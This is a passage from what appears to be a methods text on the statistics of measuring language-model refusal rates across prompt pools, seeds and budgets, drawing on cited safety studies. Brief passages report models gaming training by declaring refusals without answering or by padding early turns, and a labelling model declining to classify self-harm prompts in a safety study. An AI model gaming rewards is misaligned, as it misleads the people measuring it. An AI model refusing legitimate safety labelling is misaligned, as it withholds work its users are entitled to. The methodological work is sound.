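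The whole bank had an average score of 0.370, while the study's original 11 harmful prompts, which the researchers had assembled separately, scored 0.283. That is almost five standard deviations below the average for sets of 11 drawn from the bank, so chance in the draw cannot explain the gap. For disguised requests, such as role-play, the original set was within one standard deviation of its bank's average. These are internal scores, not refusal rates, but they show that a separately built set can fall far outside the range expected from random draws.

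Merging separately written pools also makes the overall refusal rate depend on how many prompts each source contributed. Yamaguchi and colleagues combined five benchmarks, which contributed between 200 prompts (HarmBench) and 520 (AdvBench) before duplicates were removed. AdvBench and one other benchmark supplied just over half the total. This imbalance did no harm in a study of how models come to refuse, but an overall refusal rate on this set would mainly reflect the larger benchmarks. A tester can instead calculate a rate for each source and average the rates with weights chosen in advance.

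Whether to merge pools should depend on where the prompts came from, not on the homogeneity test. With four pools, the test will often miss real differences, so a p-value above 0.05 is a weak reason to treat separately written pools as one sample. A low p-value for random draws from one bank may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check whether the program really drew at random and whether the model or judge changed between runs.

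### How much refusal changes between real prompt sets

Few studies have repeated a refusal measurement on newly written pools that follow the same specification, so testers have little data to realistically estimate the variance between pools. Most studies that use several prompt sets compare published benchmarks, which also differ in the kinds of requests they contain and often in how responses are scored.

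The closest evidence comes from *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which describes a system that writes new harmful prompts on demand, partly from reports of real incidents. The researchers ran it three times with different random seeds and ranked models by how often they refused or answered safely. On average, two runs put 96.6 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. Agreement with seven older refusal tests was lower, at 83.5 per cent of pairs (95% interval about 74 to 92 per cent). One would expect this difference if the source of the prompts affects the rankings, but the older tests also used different judges, which could explain part of it.

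The study is less useful for estimating the rates themselves. The system favours prompts on which models disagree, which widens the gaps between their rates and makes the rates unrepresentative of ordinary harmful requests. The paper also gives two very different figures for some models on what it describes as the same test. Gemma-3-27B has a safe-answer rate of 85.5 per cent in the main results and 13.5 per cent in a comparison of judges, so the rankings should also be read with caution. Even a perfectly stable ranking would not show that the rates were stable, since every model's rate could fall by 10 percentage points without changing the order.

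Other comparisons of rankings find less agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as refusal or bias. Within the safety groups, rankings on different benchmarks often correlated only weakly. Some benchmarks agreed better with those that shared their scoring format than with those in their own group. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) found that the rankings of 26 small models varied substantially between three large safety tests, AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. Small models gave many answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, and the rankings shifted depending on how these answers were scored. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from scoring rather than from the prompts.

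When two tests rank models differently, that is a failed replication only if the tests are meant to measure the same behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four tests covering three categories of risk, and found essentially no agreement between the rankings. A model can be good at one kind of safety and bad at another, so this result is little evidence of how rankings would change across new pools of similar prompts. Correlations from a handful of models are unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent tests had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18.

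Refusal rates can differ greatly between prompt sets even when the models are the same. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the average refusal rate of a fixed group of models on five sets of benign prompts that look harmful. The rate was 6.20 per cent on OR-Bench, 12.10 on XSTest, 14.00 on PHTest, 19.75 on OKTest and 40.46 on the paper's own set. That last set was bound to give a high rate, because it contains only prompts that at least one model in a test group had refused. Among the other four sets, the highest rate is still about three times the lowest.

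Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, tested models on five sets of conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request over several messages. The table shows how often two models answered safely, by refusing or by steering the conversation elsewhere, before any extra safety training:

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 54.5% | 49.2% | 5.3 points |
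| HarmBench | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10.0 points |
| MultiBreak | 59.8% | 23.8% | 36.0 points |
| CoSafe | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| MHJ | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 points |

The safe-answer rate for Llama ranges over 47 points, but the methods of attack differ, so these are not five pools of similar prompts. The first two rows are closer to a fair comparison, since the researchers used them to test new harmful requests and the other three to test new methods of attack. The rates in those two rows differ by 8.0 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. Two sets are too few to estimate the pool component usefully, but gaps of this size would not be unusual with the invented value of 4.9.

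### Does a second measurement agree with the first?

Suppose that another tester writes a new pool of 100 prompts and finds a refusal rate of 69 per cent, where pool A gave 82. To decide whether the results agree, the tester needs to know how far apart two pools can be when nothing about the model has changed. For two pools of equal size, 95 per cent of differences should be smaller than

1.96 × √(2 × (sampling variance + pool component))

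The formula includes a factor of 2 because both measurements vary. With a refusal rate near 80 per cent and 100 prompts per pool, two random draws from one bank can differ by 1.96 × √(2 × 16) = 11 points by chance. For separately written pools, variation between pools raises this limit to 1.96 × √(2 × 40), or about 17.5 points. The difference of 13 points would be surprising if both pools came from one bank, but not if different teams wrote them.

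Beyer and colleagues note that commonly used safety sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. For that range, with the invented pool component of 24, the limits are

| Prompts in each pool | Random draws from one bank | Separately written pools |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 points | 17.5 points |
| 200 | 7.8 points | 15.7 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 14.5 points |

Larger pools make it possible to detect much smaller differences in refusal rate when both pools come from one bank, but they help little when the pools have different authors. The limit on differences expected from chance also depends on the refusal rate. For two random draws of 100 prompts, it is about 14 points at a refusal rate of 50 per cent and 6 points at 95 per cent.

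Checking whether the new rate falls inside the first pool's 95% interval is too strict. Even when both pools are random draws from one bank, the new rate falls outside that interval about one time in six.

The limits apply to two pools chosen before anyone saw the results. Pools B and C differ by 14 points, more than the 11-point limit for a single pair, but they are the lowest and highest of four. With four random draws of 100, the gap between the lowest and highest must exceed about 14.5 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The homogeneity test also narrowly missed significance at that level.

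For separately written pools, the limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the pool component. Four pools give a poor estimate, and allowing for this by replacing 1.96 with 3.18 raises the limit from 17 to 28 points. A tester with only one earlier pool cannot estimate the component and must use an estimate from similar tests. It is then more honest to report the difference and the value of the pool component that would explain it.

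Agreement under this rule means only that the data do not show a difference. If two random draws of 100 prompts give refusal rates of 80 and 75 per cent, they agree, but the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −7 to 17 points. To show that a new model's refusal rate is no more than 5 points below the old one's, a tester needs an interval that excludes any larger drop, which takes far more prompts or a better design.

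### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Giving both models the same prompts is better than giving each its own pool. Almost every model refuses plainly harmful prompts, while borderline ones get more mixed results. With separate pools, one model may get more borderline prompts by chance. A shared pool removes much of this chance variation from the comparison.

Suppose that a second invented model takes pool A and refuses 74 of the 100 prompts, compared with the first model's 82. Their answers divide as follows:

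| | Second model refuses | Second model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First model refuses | 72 | 10 |
| First model does not refuse | 2 | 16 |

The 88 prompts on which the models agree contribute nothing to the difference of 8 points. It comes entirely from the other 12. If b is the number of prompts that only the first model refuses, c the number that only the second refuses and n the size of the pool, then

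standard error of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n ) ÷ n

With b = 10, c = 2 and n = 100, this gives 3.4 points, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 15 points. If the two rates had come from separate random draws of 100 prompts, the standard error would have been 5.8 points and the interval about −3 to 19. An exact test treats the 12 disagreements as coin tosses. If the models were equally likely to refuse, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4 per cent of the time.

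Shared prompts also reduce the effect of the pool, provided that whatever makes one pool easier to refuse affects both models. Suppose the second model then runs the other three pools:

| Pool | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| B | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| C | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| D | 76% | 69% | 7 points |

The mean difference is 7 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 6.3 for the first model's rates. Using the four differences as the sample gives a 95% interval of 7 ± 4.7 points. The tester can say that the first model refuses more often on pools of this kind, even though its own average has a margin of 10 points. If the second model's four rates had come from four other pools, the interval would be about 7 ± 9.6 points, which includes zero. The calculation should use only pools that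 both models completed.

Results on shared test items tend to rise and fall together in real data too. In the tool-selection study, each master seed determined one set of 200 user requests, which was used for all five kinds of misleading tool. Seed 17 gave the lowest success rate for every kind, and seed 31337 gave the highest or joint highest. Comparing one kind of tool under seed 17 with another kind under seed 31337 would have mixed the effect of the tools with the effect of the requests.

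The same method works for one model under two conditions. In *ASK, RELAX, OR ACT?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,080 decision tasks twice, once with the original instructions and once with explicit rules for the form of the answer. Because the tasks were identical, they could count how many decisions changed in each direction. Far more changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which is stronger evidence than two averages from different tasks. For refusals, researchers can likewise count the prompts that changed from refusal to compliance and those that changed from compliance to refusal.

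Pairing helps less when the models react differently to a change of prompts. Llama answered safely more often than Qwen on all five of Ma and colleagues' sets, but its lead ranged from 2.3 points on CoSafe to 36.0 on MultiBreak. A tester who had used only CoSafe would have called the models nearly equal. The lead still varied less than either model's rate, with a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with 17 for Llama's rates and 25 for Qwen's.

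## Dividing a limited compute budget

The average over pools A to D was 80 per cent, with a margin of about 10 points. Suppose the tester finds that margin too wide and can afford a new study of 2,000 answers. The tester could spend the money on more pools, more prompts in each pool or more answers to each prompt.

### The planning formula

Let K be the number of pools (an earlier formula used K for repeated answers), n the number of prompts in each pool and R the number of answers to each prompt. Then

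variance of the mean refusal rate = pool component ÷ K + between-prompt variance ÷ (K × n) + within-prompt variance ÷ (K × n × R)

This extends the earlier formula from one pool to K pools. The study now has K × n prompts, but the pool component averages out only over the K pools.

The invented example has already supplied the components. The pool component was 24 squared points, or 0.0024 when refusal rates run from 0 to 1. The between-prompt variance was 0.12 and the within-prompt variance 0.04. Here are five ways to spend 2,000 answers:

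| Design | Pool part | Prompt part | Answer part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pool of 400 prompts, asked 5 times | 0.00240 | 0.00030 | 0.00002 | 5.2 points |
| 1 pool of 2,000 prompts, asked once | 0.00240 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 | 5.0 points |
| 4 pools of 100 prompts, asked 5 times | 0.00060 | 0.00030 | 0.00002 | 3.0 points |
| 4 pools of 500 prompts, asked once | 0.00060 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 | 2.6 points |
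| 10 pools of 200 prompts, asked once | 0.00024 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 | 1.8 points |

The answer part is the same in every row because every design buys 2,000 answers. Repeating a prompt therefore gains nothing over asking a new one, provided that both cost the same. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for experiments on judges: with a fixed total number of calls, one part of the noise from individual calls stays constant however the experimenter divides them. (That study's formula also has a part that only repeats reduce, which a plain refusal rate lacks.)

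With a single pool, the standard error can't fall below 4.9 points, however many prompts the pool holds, and this floor can't be estimated from that pool's data alone. Dividing the same 2,000 prompts among more pools lowers both the standard error and the multiplier from the t distribution. Four pools of 500 prompts give a margin of error of 3.18 × 2.6, or about 8 points, and ten pools of 200 give 2.26 × 1.8, or about 4 points.

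These figures depend on a very rough estimate of the pool component, based on four pools. If the true component were zero, four pools of 500 and ten pools of 200 would both have a standard error of 0.9 points. Spreading the same number of prompts over more pools therefore lowers the standard error if the pools differ and leaves it unchanged if they don't.

### Other claims and other aims

For a claim about only the prompts tested, the pool and prompt parts drop out of the formula, and only repeats reduce the error. For 100 fixed prompts, the standard error is 2.0 points with one answer each, 0.9 with five and 0.4 with twenty. For a claim about many more prompts from the same four sources, only the pool part drops out. With 2,000 answers in total, the standard error is then 0.9 points for 500 prompts per pool asked once each, and 1.8 for 100 prompts per pool asked five times each.

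Testers also need repeated answers to find prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when a tester combines several temperatures. Those numbers come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and are meant to identify each prompt's most common label, but finding rare failures takes more answers. If a model complies with a prompt 10 per cent of the time, a tester needs 29 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing both compliance and refusal, so 2,000 answers cover only 68 prompts.

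A plan that takes less compute is to ask every prompt a few times, then spend the remaining runs on those with mixed labels. A prompt's wording also helps somewhat in predicting which prompts are unstable. Larsen trained a simple classifier on features such as word length and the number of obviously harmful words. Given one stable and one unstable prompt, it would rate the unstable one as more likely to be unstable about 73 per cent of the time. Prompts of several sentences tended to be less stable, and prompts with words such as "bomb" more stable. Larsen treats this analysis as exploratory, so it can help decide which prompts to test first but doesn't justify skipping the others.

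The refusal rate should come from the first round only. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90 per cent of the time, and the tester asks it five times and adds 15 answers if the labels are mixed. If all five answers are refusals, the score stays at 100 per cent. If they are mixed, the extra answers raise a low score towards 90 per cent. The prompt would therefore score about 94 per cent on average.

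### When pools or prompts cost more than answers

The table assumes that money buys answers and that everything else is free. In practice, each new pool needs a team that understands the specification and someone to check its work. If each prompt is asked once, the number of prompts per pool that gives the smallest error for the money is

n = √( F × (between-prompt + within-prompt variance) ÷ pool component )

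where F is the fixed cost of a pool divided by the cost of writing one more prompt and running it. If setting up a pool costs as much as 600 prompts, then n = √(600 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0024) = 200. If it costs as much as 2,400, n is 400, so a fourfold rise in the fixed cost only doubles the best size. A tester who can afford just one pool should narrow the claim to prompts from that source.

A similar rule gives the best number of answers per prompt:

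R = √( W × within-prompt variance ÷ between-prompt variance )

W is the cost of writing a prompt divided by the cost of one answer. With the invented components, asking each prompt twice is best when W is 12, and asking five times is best when W is 75. A W of 75 is realistic when paid specialists write the prompts and a small model gives short answers. When a program generates prompts almost free of charge, asking each prompt once is best.

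### Decision studies

The calculations above are a small example of a decision study, a method from generalizability theory, which researchers in education developed for exams. An exam mark depends partly on which questions came up and who marked them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* likewise describes the items, judges and occasions behind a benchmark score as a sample of those the tester could have used. A generalizability study first varies each of these sources of variation and estimates its variance component. A decision study then puts those components into the planning formula with other numbers of items, judges or repeats to predict the error of designs that nobody has run.

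Messing projected the standard error of 360 designs for judging answers to AILuminate prompts. The starting point was 141 answers, each labelled once by one judge with one wording of the instructions. The projections in the current version of the paper are:

| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer answers, more judges | the same | 9% lower |
| 141 answers, 3 wordings, 3 judges, labelled once | 9 times as much | 49% lower |
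| 141 answers, 5 wordings, 3 judges, labelled 8 times | 120 times as much | a further 5% lower |

If every call were independent, nine times as many calls would have cut the standard error by 67 per cent, and 120 times as many by 91 per cent. On Messing's curve, the lowest error achievable with a given number of calls barely falls beyond about 1,000 calls.

Most of the gain came from averaging over three judges instead of using one, which cut the standard error by 38 per cent. Going by the published variance shares, doubling the answers in the largest design would cut its standard error by only about a tenth. Repeats contributed less than 0.5 per cent of that design's variance, so adding more would barely reduce it. In another of Messing's tests, where judges rated the political leaning of texts, doubling the items would have cut the variance by 31 per cent, and adding two wordings would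 have cut it by 11 per cent.

A tester measuring refusals can use this method but not Messing's numbers. Messing's repeats were new labels for the same saved answer, so they don't measure how answers vary when the model is asked again. All the prompts also came from one demonstration set, so the numbers leave out the pool component.

Messing's second budget study queried the models again, using 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Asking every question three times wasted two thirds of the calls. Asking each question once did better until the 200 questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The best plan asked every question once before asking any again in new wordings. With a large budget, its error was half that of asking every question three times.

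The judge can also limit a comparison between models, because it may favour one model's style, and adding prompts won't average that bias away. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect with nine judges that scored the quality of answers from 42 systems. On one benchmark, a single judge needed 153 items (153 calls per system) to rank the systems as reliably as two judges did with 30 items (60 calls). The nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, one judge and enough items could reach the usual standard of reliability on three of the four benchmarks. The effect may be smaller for refusals, because labelling a refusal leaves less room for taste than scoring quality.

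### Running a pilot first

A decision study needs estimates of the variance components, and a pilot can supply some of them with relatively few calls. Messing advises using at least 30 items, three wordings, two judges and three repeats, or about 540 calls. A smaller pilot of 180 calls, with two wordings and one judge, can suggest which source of variance is largest.

To test the idea, Messing compared estimates from a subset of 2,430 calls with those from the full study of 20,250. The judge and the items were the two main sources of variance in both, but the items ranked first in the subset and the judge ranked first in the full study. This difference is expected, because the full study had five times as many items to average over. The subset's items were drawn from the full study, so the test doesn't show how well a pilot on other items would have done.

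A pilot on a cheaper model is less reliable, though the order of priorities carries over better than the predicted margin of error. In Messing's simulations, components carried over from one model to a noisier or steadier one were wrong by 55 to 154 per cent, but using them led to the wrong choice of improvement only 9 to 13 per cent of the time.

Suppose a tester runs a pilot with 30 prompts from each of four pools, asking each prompt three times, for 360 answers. This gives reasonable estimates of the between-prompt and within-prompt variances, but a poor estimate of the between-pool variance. Chance alone gives each pool's measured refusal rate a variance of 0.0044, nearly twice the between-pool variance of 0.0024. It is better to take the between-pool variance from earlier tests and check the plan with values half and twice as large. At 0.0012 and 0.0048, ten pools of 200 prompts give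 standard errors of 1.4 and 2.4 points.

Pilots also expose technical faults. The service Anand used to send requests stored its responses, and at first 99.8 per cent of the repeats were exact copies, so the repeat noise appeared to be zero. A tester should check that repeated requests produce new answers before concluding that a model is perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty replies because Anand had allowed them only enough text for a score, with no room for reasoning.

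### How many prompts a difference requires

The smallest difference that would change a decision should determine the size of a study. For example, if a developer would delay a release over a 5-point drop in the refusal rate on harmful prompts, but not a 1-point drop, the tester needs enough prompts to detect a 5-point drop reliably.

Power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the luck of the draw. If two models answer the same n prompts once each, the number needed is

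n = 2.8² × (D − d²) ÷ d²

where d is the smallest difference that matters and D is the share of prompts on which the models disagree. The two invented models disagreed on 12 of 100 prompts. With D = 0.12 and d = 0.05, the tester needs about 370 prompts. Detecting 2.5 points takes about 1,500, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. If each model had its own random draw of prompts and refused about 80 per cent, detecting 5 points would take about 1,000 prompts per model.

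These numbers apply only to prompts from the same sources. If the difference in refusal rate between the models varies from pool to pool with a standard deviation of 4 points, the tester needs at least six pools to detect an average difference of 5 points, however many prompts each pool holds.

Anand calculates the smallest detectable difference as 1.96 standard errors of the difference, without the extra 0.84, so a real difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. Even by this lenient measure, many published improvements are too small for the benchmarks to detect. At the benchmarks' usual numbers of items and with one judge, the smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28. However, Anand used the same general scoring instructions throughout and found that the instructions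 written for one benchmark, MT-Bench, separated models better, so some of the published improvements may be easier to detect than this comparison suggests.

### Why stopping at a clear result distorts it

Checking the results after every 100 prompts and stopping once the difference is significant raises the false positive rate, because each check is another chance for a significant difference to arise by luck. If two models are equally likely to refuse, a single test at the 5 per cent threshold will show a significant difference 5 per cent of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, at least one will do so about 19 per cent of the time.

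Stopping early also exaggerates real differences. Suppose the true difference is 5 points and the models disagree on 12 per cent of prompts. After 100 prompts the standard error is 3.4 points, so an observed difference must be at least about 6.7 points to be significant. Any tester who stops there with a significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate the difference.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts in advance. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can plan when to check the results and use a stricter significance threshold at each check. With five evenly spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.6 per cent keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent. Running out of money doesn't cause this distortion, provided that the timing doesn't depend on the results.

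### Running whole blocks

The order in which a tester collects answers determines which comparisons are possible if the study is interrupted. Suppose the tester wants to compare five training checkpoints on pools A to D, with one answer to each of the 100 prompts in a pool, and the computing time runs out after 1,200 of the 2,000 answers. If the tester ran one checkpoint at a time, the first three have results on all four pools and the last two have none. If the tester ran all five checkpoints on one pool before starting the next, every checkpoint has results on A and B. Two checkpoints also have results on pool C, which the tester can leave out of the main comparison or include with an analysis that accounts for the missing data.

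A block is one pool together with all its conditions. The second plan compares all five checkpoints fairly on 200 shared prompts, though with a wider margin of error than the full study would have had. Under the first plan, the refusal rates of the last two checkpoints can be estimated only with assumptions about how refusal changes during training.

The tester should run the pools in random order. If the easiest pools or those that need the least compute went first and the study stopped early, the completed pools would be unrepresentative. The tester should also randomize the order of the checkpoints within each block. Otherwise, a change in the server software or the judge partway through could affect the later checkpoints most and look like an effect of training. Dividing each pool into smaller batches with the same mix of harm categories further limits how much data is lost if the study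 stops. If all five checkpoints finish 25 prompts before starting the next 25, even a partly completed pool is usable.

If the plan includes repeated answers, they should come last. One pass through every pool, checkpoint and prompt provides most of the precision, so little is lost if the run is interrupted during the second pass.

Running in blocks adds loading time when the tester has to load each checkpoint onto the machine. In this example, going pool by pool takes 20 loads, compared with five when each checkpoint runs only once. Blocks of two pools take ten loads, and an interruption after 1,200 answers would still leave all five checkpoints with complete results on two pools.

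## Drawing conclusions when some seeds or pools were not run

Running a study in blocks limits the damage from an interruption, but some runs may still be missing because a server failed or the tester couldn't afford a second training run. Missing runs widen the margin of error because they leave less information about how much the results vary. They can also bias the average if they would have given different results from the completed runs. More runs of the kind that succeeded would narrow the margin of error but not remove the bias.

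### How the margin grows as replicates fall

A replicate is one of the repeated pools or training runs from which a tester estimates the spread. For k replicates, the 95% interval is

mean ± t × standard deviation ÷ √k

where t is the multiplier from the t distribution. The table shows the margin of error if the replicates have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, as pools A to D did.

| Replicates | Multiplier | Margin of error |
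|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 7.9 points |
| 4 | 3.18 | 10 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | 16 points |
| 2 | 12.7 | 57 points |
| 1 | none | unknown |

If the tester already knew the standard deviation, going from four replicates to two would widen the interval by a factor of only 1.4. The rest of the widening comes from estimating the standard deviation from two results, which may be close together by chance. The estimate is less than a tenth of the true value about 8 per cent of the time with two replicates, compared with about 0.1 per cent with four. The multiplier has to be large enough to allow for such underestimates.

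With two replicates, the interval also depends heavily on which two the tester has. Pools B and D (74 and 76 per cent) give 75 ± 12.7, while pools B and C (74 and 88 per cent) give 81 ± 89, which covers every possible rate. A single replicate gives no interval, because the variance formula divides by the number of replicates minus one, which is zero.

A bootstrap does not solve this problem. Resampling pools B and D can only produce means of 74, 75 or 76, so the interval runs from 74 to 76. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examines the same problem in programs that learn to play Atari games, where researchers often have only three to five training runs per game. Bootstrap intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to contain the true mean close to 95 per cent of the time, but five to ten runs per game were enough for a score averaged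 over all the games.

The lower number does not apply to refusal rates. Each Atari game has its own training runs, so luck in one game is independent of luck in the others. A single trained language model is tested on every prompt pool, so an unlucky training seed can affect the results on all of them together.

### Training seeds are the first to go

Adding a pool requires only some prompts and a little computing time, but adding a training seed requires a whole training run. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run fine-tuning experiments only once because of the expense. Their own study used five seeds and produced 150 checkpoints. It found mainly that further training on harmless data made models fulfil more unsafe requests, an effect large enough that one run would probably have revealed it. Smaller effects were less certain. For example, the study's Llama models fulfilled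 more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one trained model could have found the opposite.

Two other studies show how differently training seeds can behave. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, the small model SmolLM2-1.7B answered 12,148 multiple-choice questions that gave no basis for choosing between two people, so the right answer was "unknown". The share of "unknown" answers is a kind of refusal rate. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained Gemma-4-12B on 465 pairs of better and worse answers, then measured refusal on 1,319 benign and 655 harmful prompts.

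| Model and training | Training seeds | Lowest and highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, human-written answers | 3 | 15.0 and 22.0% |
| SmolLM2, answers from a larger model | 3 | 13.2 and 15.0% |
| SmolLM2, with added examples of when to decline | 3 | 21.0 and 30.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, benign prompts | 5 | 40.5 and 41.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B, harmful prompts | 5 | 84.7 and 85.2% |

A single seed could have been misleading for SmolLM2. With seed 42, the refusal rate was 15.0 per cent after training on human-written answers and 14.4 per cent after training on a larger model's answers, so the two recipes look equivalent. With another seed, training on human-written answers gave 22.0 per cent, at least 7 points above the other recipe.

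Two seeds could also have misled. The recipe with added examples gave 21.0 per cent with the first seed, 21.9 with the second and 30.8 with the third. Anyone who stopped after two might have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. The large multiplier guards against this mistake. When it is applied to the first two results, the expected range for a third run is about 12 to 31 per cent.

Models with similar refusal rates can also decline different questions. *What the Abstention Option Measures* compares pairs of models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. In pairs trained on human-written answers, when one model declined a question, the other chose the stereotyped person between 1.7 and 22.9 per cent of the time.

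Gemma's rates barely moved, probably partly because it had far less additional training than SmolLM2 (465 pairs against more than 50,000 prompts), though the models and tests also differ. Lyu and Rahmani's 95% interval for harmful prompts is only 0.2 points either side of the mean. They state that it covers variation between training seeds but leaves out, among other things, the choice of benchmark prompts. With 655 prompts and a refusal rate of 85%, sampling the prompts alone adds a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the published interval is far too narrow for a claim about harmful prompts in general.

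A few seeds can be enough when the effect is large and the spread is small. Lyu and Rahmani also trained Gemma with two sets of preference labels, using the same five seeds for each. The refusal rate on benign prompts differed by an average of 5.11 ± 0.42 points. The first two seeds alone would have given 5.2 ± 3.4 points, an interval that still excludes zero.

Running more seeds does not make up for using only one benchmark or one judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

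### When only pools A and C ran

Suppose the tester runs the four invented pools again on a later training checkpoint:

| Pool | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 78% | −4 points |
| B | 74% | 68% | −6 points |
| C | 88% | 82% | −6 points |
| D | 76% | 72% | −4 points |
| Mean | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

Suppose that pools B and D were not run at the later checkpoint. Coverage is still 75 per cent, or six of the eight combinations of pool and checkpoint. The mean refusal rate of A and C at the later checkpoint is 80 per cent, the same as the mean of all four pools at the first checkpoint. A curve through the two averages is therefore flat, although refusal fell in every pool.

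The two averages describe different prompts. A and C are the pools on which the model refuses most, and their mean at the first checkpoint was 85 per cent. Comparing these same two pools at both checkpoints gives a fall from 85 to 80 per cent, which recovers the change of −5 points. However, the estimate is less precise because it uses only two pools. The mean of their changes, −4 and −6, has a standard error of 1 point, and with the multiplier of 12.7 the interval runs from −17.7 to +7.7.

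That interval is for pools from many teams. To estimate the change for further prompts from the sources of A and C, the tester can use the 200 prompts labeled at both checkpoints. If 15 of them changed from refusal to another answer and five changed the opposite way, the formula for paired prompts gives a change in refusal rate of −5 ± 4.3 points. That would show a fall only for prompts from those two sources.

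### Why the runs are missing

Statisticians sort missing data by cause. Results are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one does not depend on what it would have been, as when a power cut stops a study whose pools were in random order. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the tester has recorded, such as the pool. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the lost result itself, even after the tester allows for everything on record.

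The same gap can have any of these causes. If B and D contain long prompts that overloaded the server, the cause is a property of the pools, and comparing each of A and C with its own earlier results avoids the distortion, provided refusal rates changed about equally in all pools. But the later checkpoint may have started answering the requests in B and D at such length that those runs hit a time limit. The fall in refusal would then have caused the gap, and the results from A and C would understate that fall.

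Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, describes a loss of this kind in a study of mathematical reasoning. One method sampled eight solutions to a problem and put them into a single prompt so that the model could pick the best. The server allowed 4,096 tokens per request, and 151 requests failed because the solutions were too long. Harder problems have longer solutions, so the failures removed the harder ones.

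For the smallest model, 78 of 150 competition problems remained. A plain method that writes one solution scored 67.9 per cent on those 78 and 47.3 per cent on all 150, which implies only about 25 per cent on the 72 missing problems. One self-correction method was significantly worse than repeated sampling on the full set, but not on the 78. The longest remaining set of solutions had 3,997 tokens, just under the limit, which was a warning sign. Mirzaei raised the limit to 16,384 tokens and reran the failed requests until none were missing.

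Time-outs and length limits could affect refusal rates in the same way, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts and a time limit removes half of the other 20 answers. The observed refusal rate is then 80 of 90, or 89 per cent. If the true rate later falls to 75 per cent and the time limit again removes half of the other answers, the observed rate is 86 per cent. The observed fall is 3 points instead of 5, and the two observed rates are 9 and 11 points too high.

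Lyu and Rahmani's data show how unequal such losses could be. They stopped every answer at 200 tokens, and 70 per cent of answers to benign prompts reached that limit, compared with 18 per cent of answers to harmful ones. They kept the unfinished answers, and their phrase list examined only the first 400 characters, so few labels, if any, were lost to the limit. Had they discarded unfinished answers, most of the benign results would have disappeared. Those results would have included some refusals, because the detector counted 41 per cent of the benign answers as refusals, so at least 11 per cent of the benign answers were both refusals and long enough to reach the limit.

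A length limit can also remove refusals. Some models deliberate in writing before they reply, and may reach the limit on a difficult request before replying. When Ma and colleagues trained models to state a decision before replying, they penalised any turn whose deliberation left no room for a reply, since otherwise a model could score well by declaring a refusal and never answering. They also capped each turn separately, because under a single limit for the whole conversation their models learned to write long replies to the easy early messages, which left the later, harder turns cut off or unanswered. The harmful request comes last in their attacks, so the missing replies would have been the most important ones for measuring refusals.

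The labelling model can also cause gaps. Lyu and Rahmani had Llama-3.3-70B classify 200 prompts, and it returned usable output for 192, or 96 per cent. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts that sought harmful content about self-harm, so coverage in that group was only 64 per cent. The model declined to classify those eight and recommended seeking help. A judge that reads harmful answers may fail in a similar way, so a tester should count failures separately by pool, harm category and checkpoint before assuming that the failures don't matter.

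### Using only the pools that ran everywhere

Rerunning the missing combinations is the best remedy if the model, judge and settings are still available. Otherwise, the simplest comparison uses only the pools that every checkpoint completed. This needs no statistical model, but applying the result to the other pools assumes that refusal rates changed by a similar amount there.

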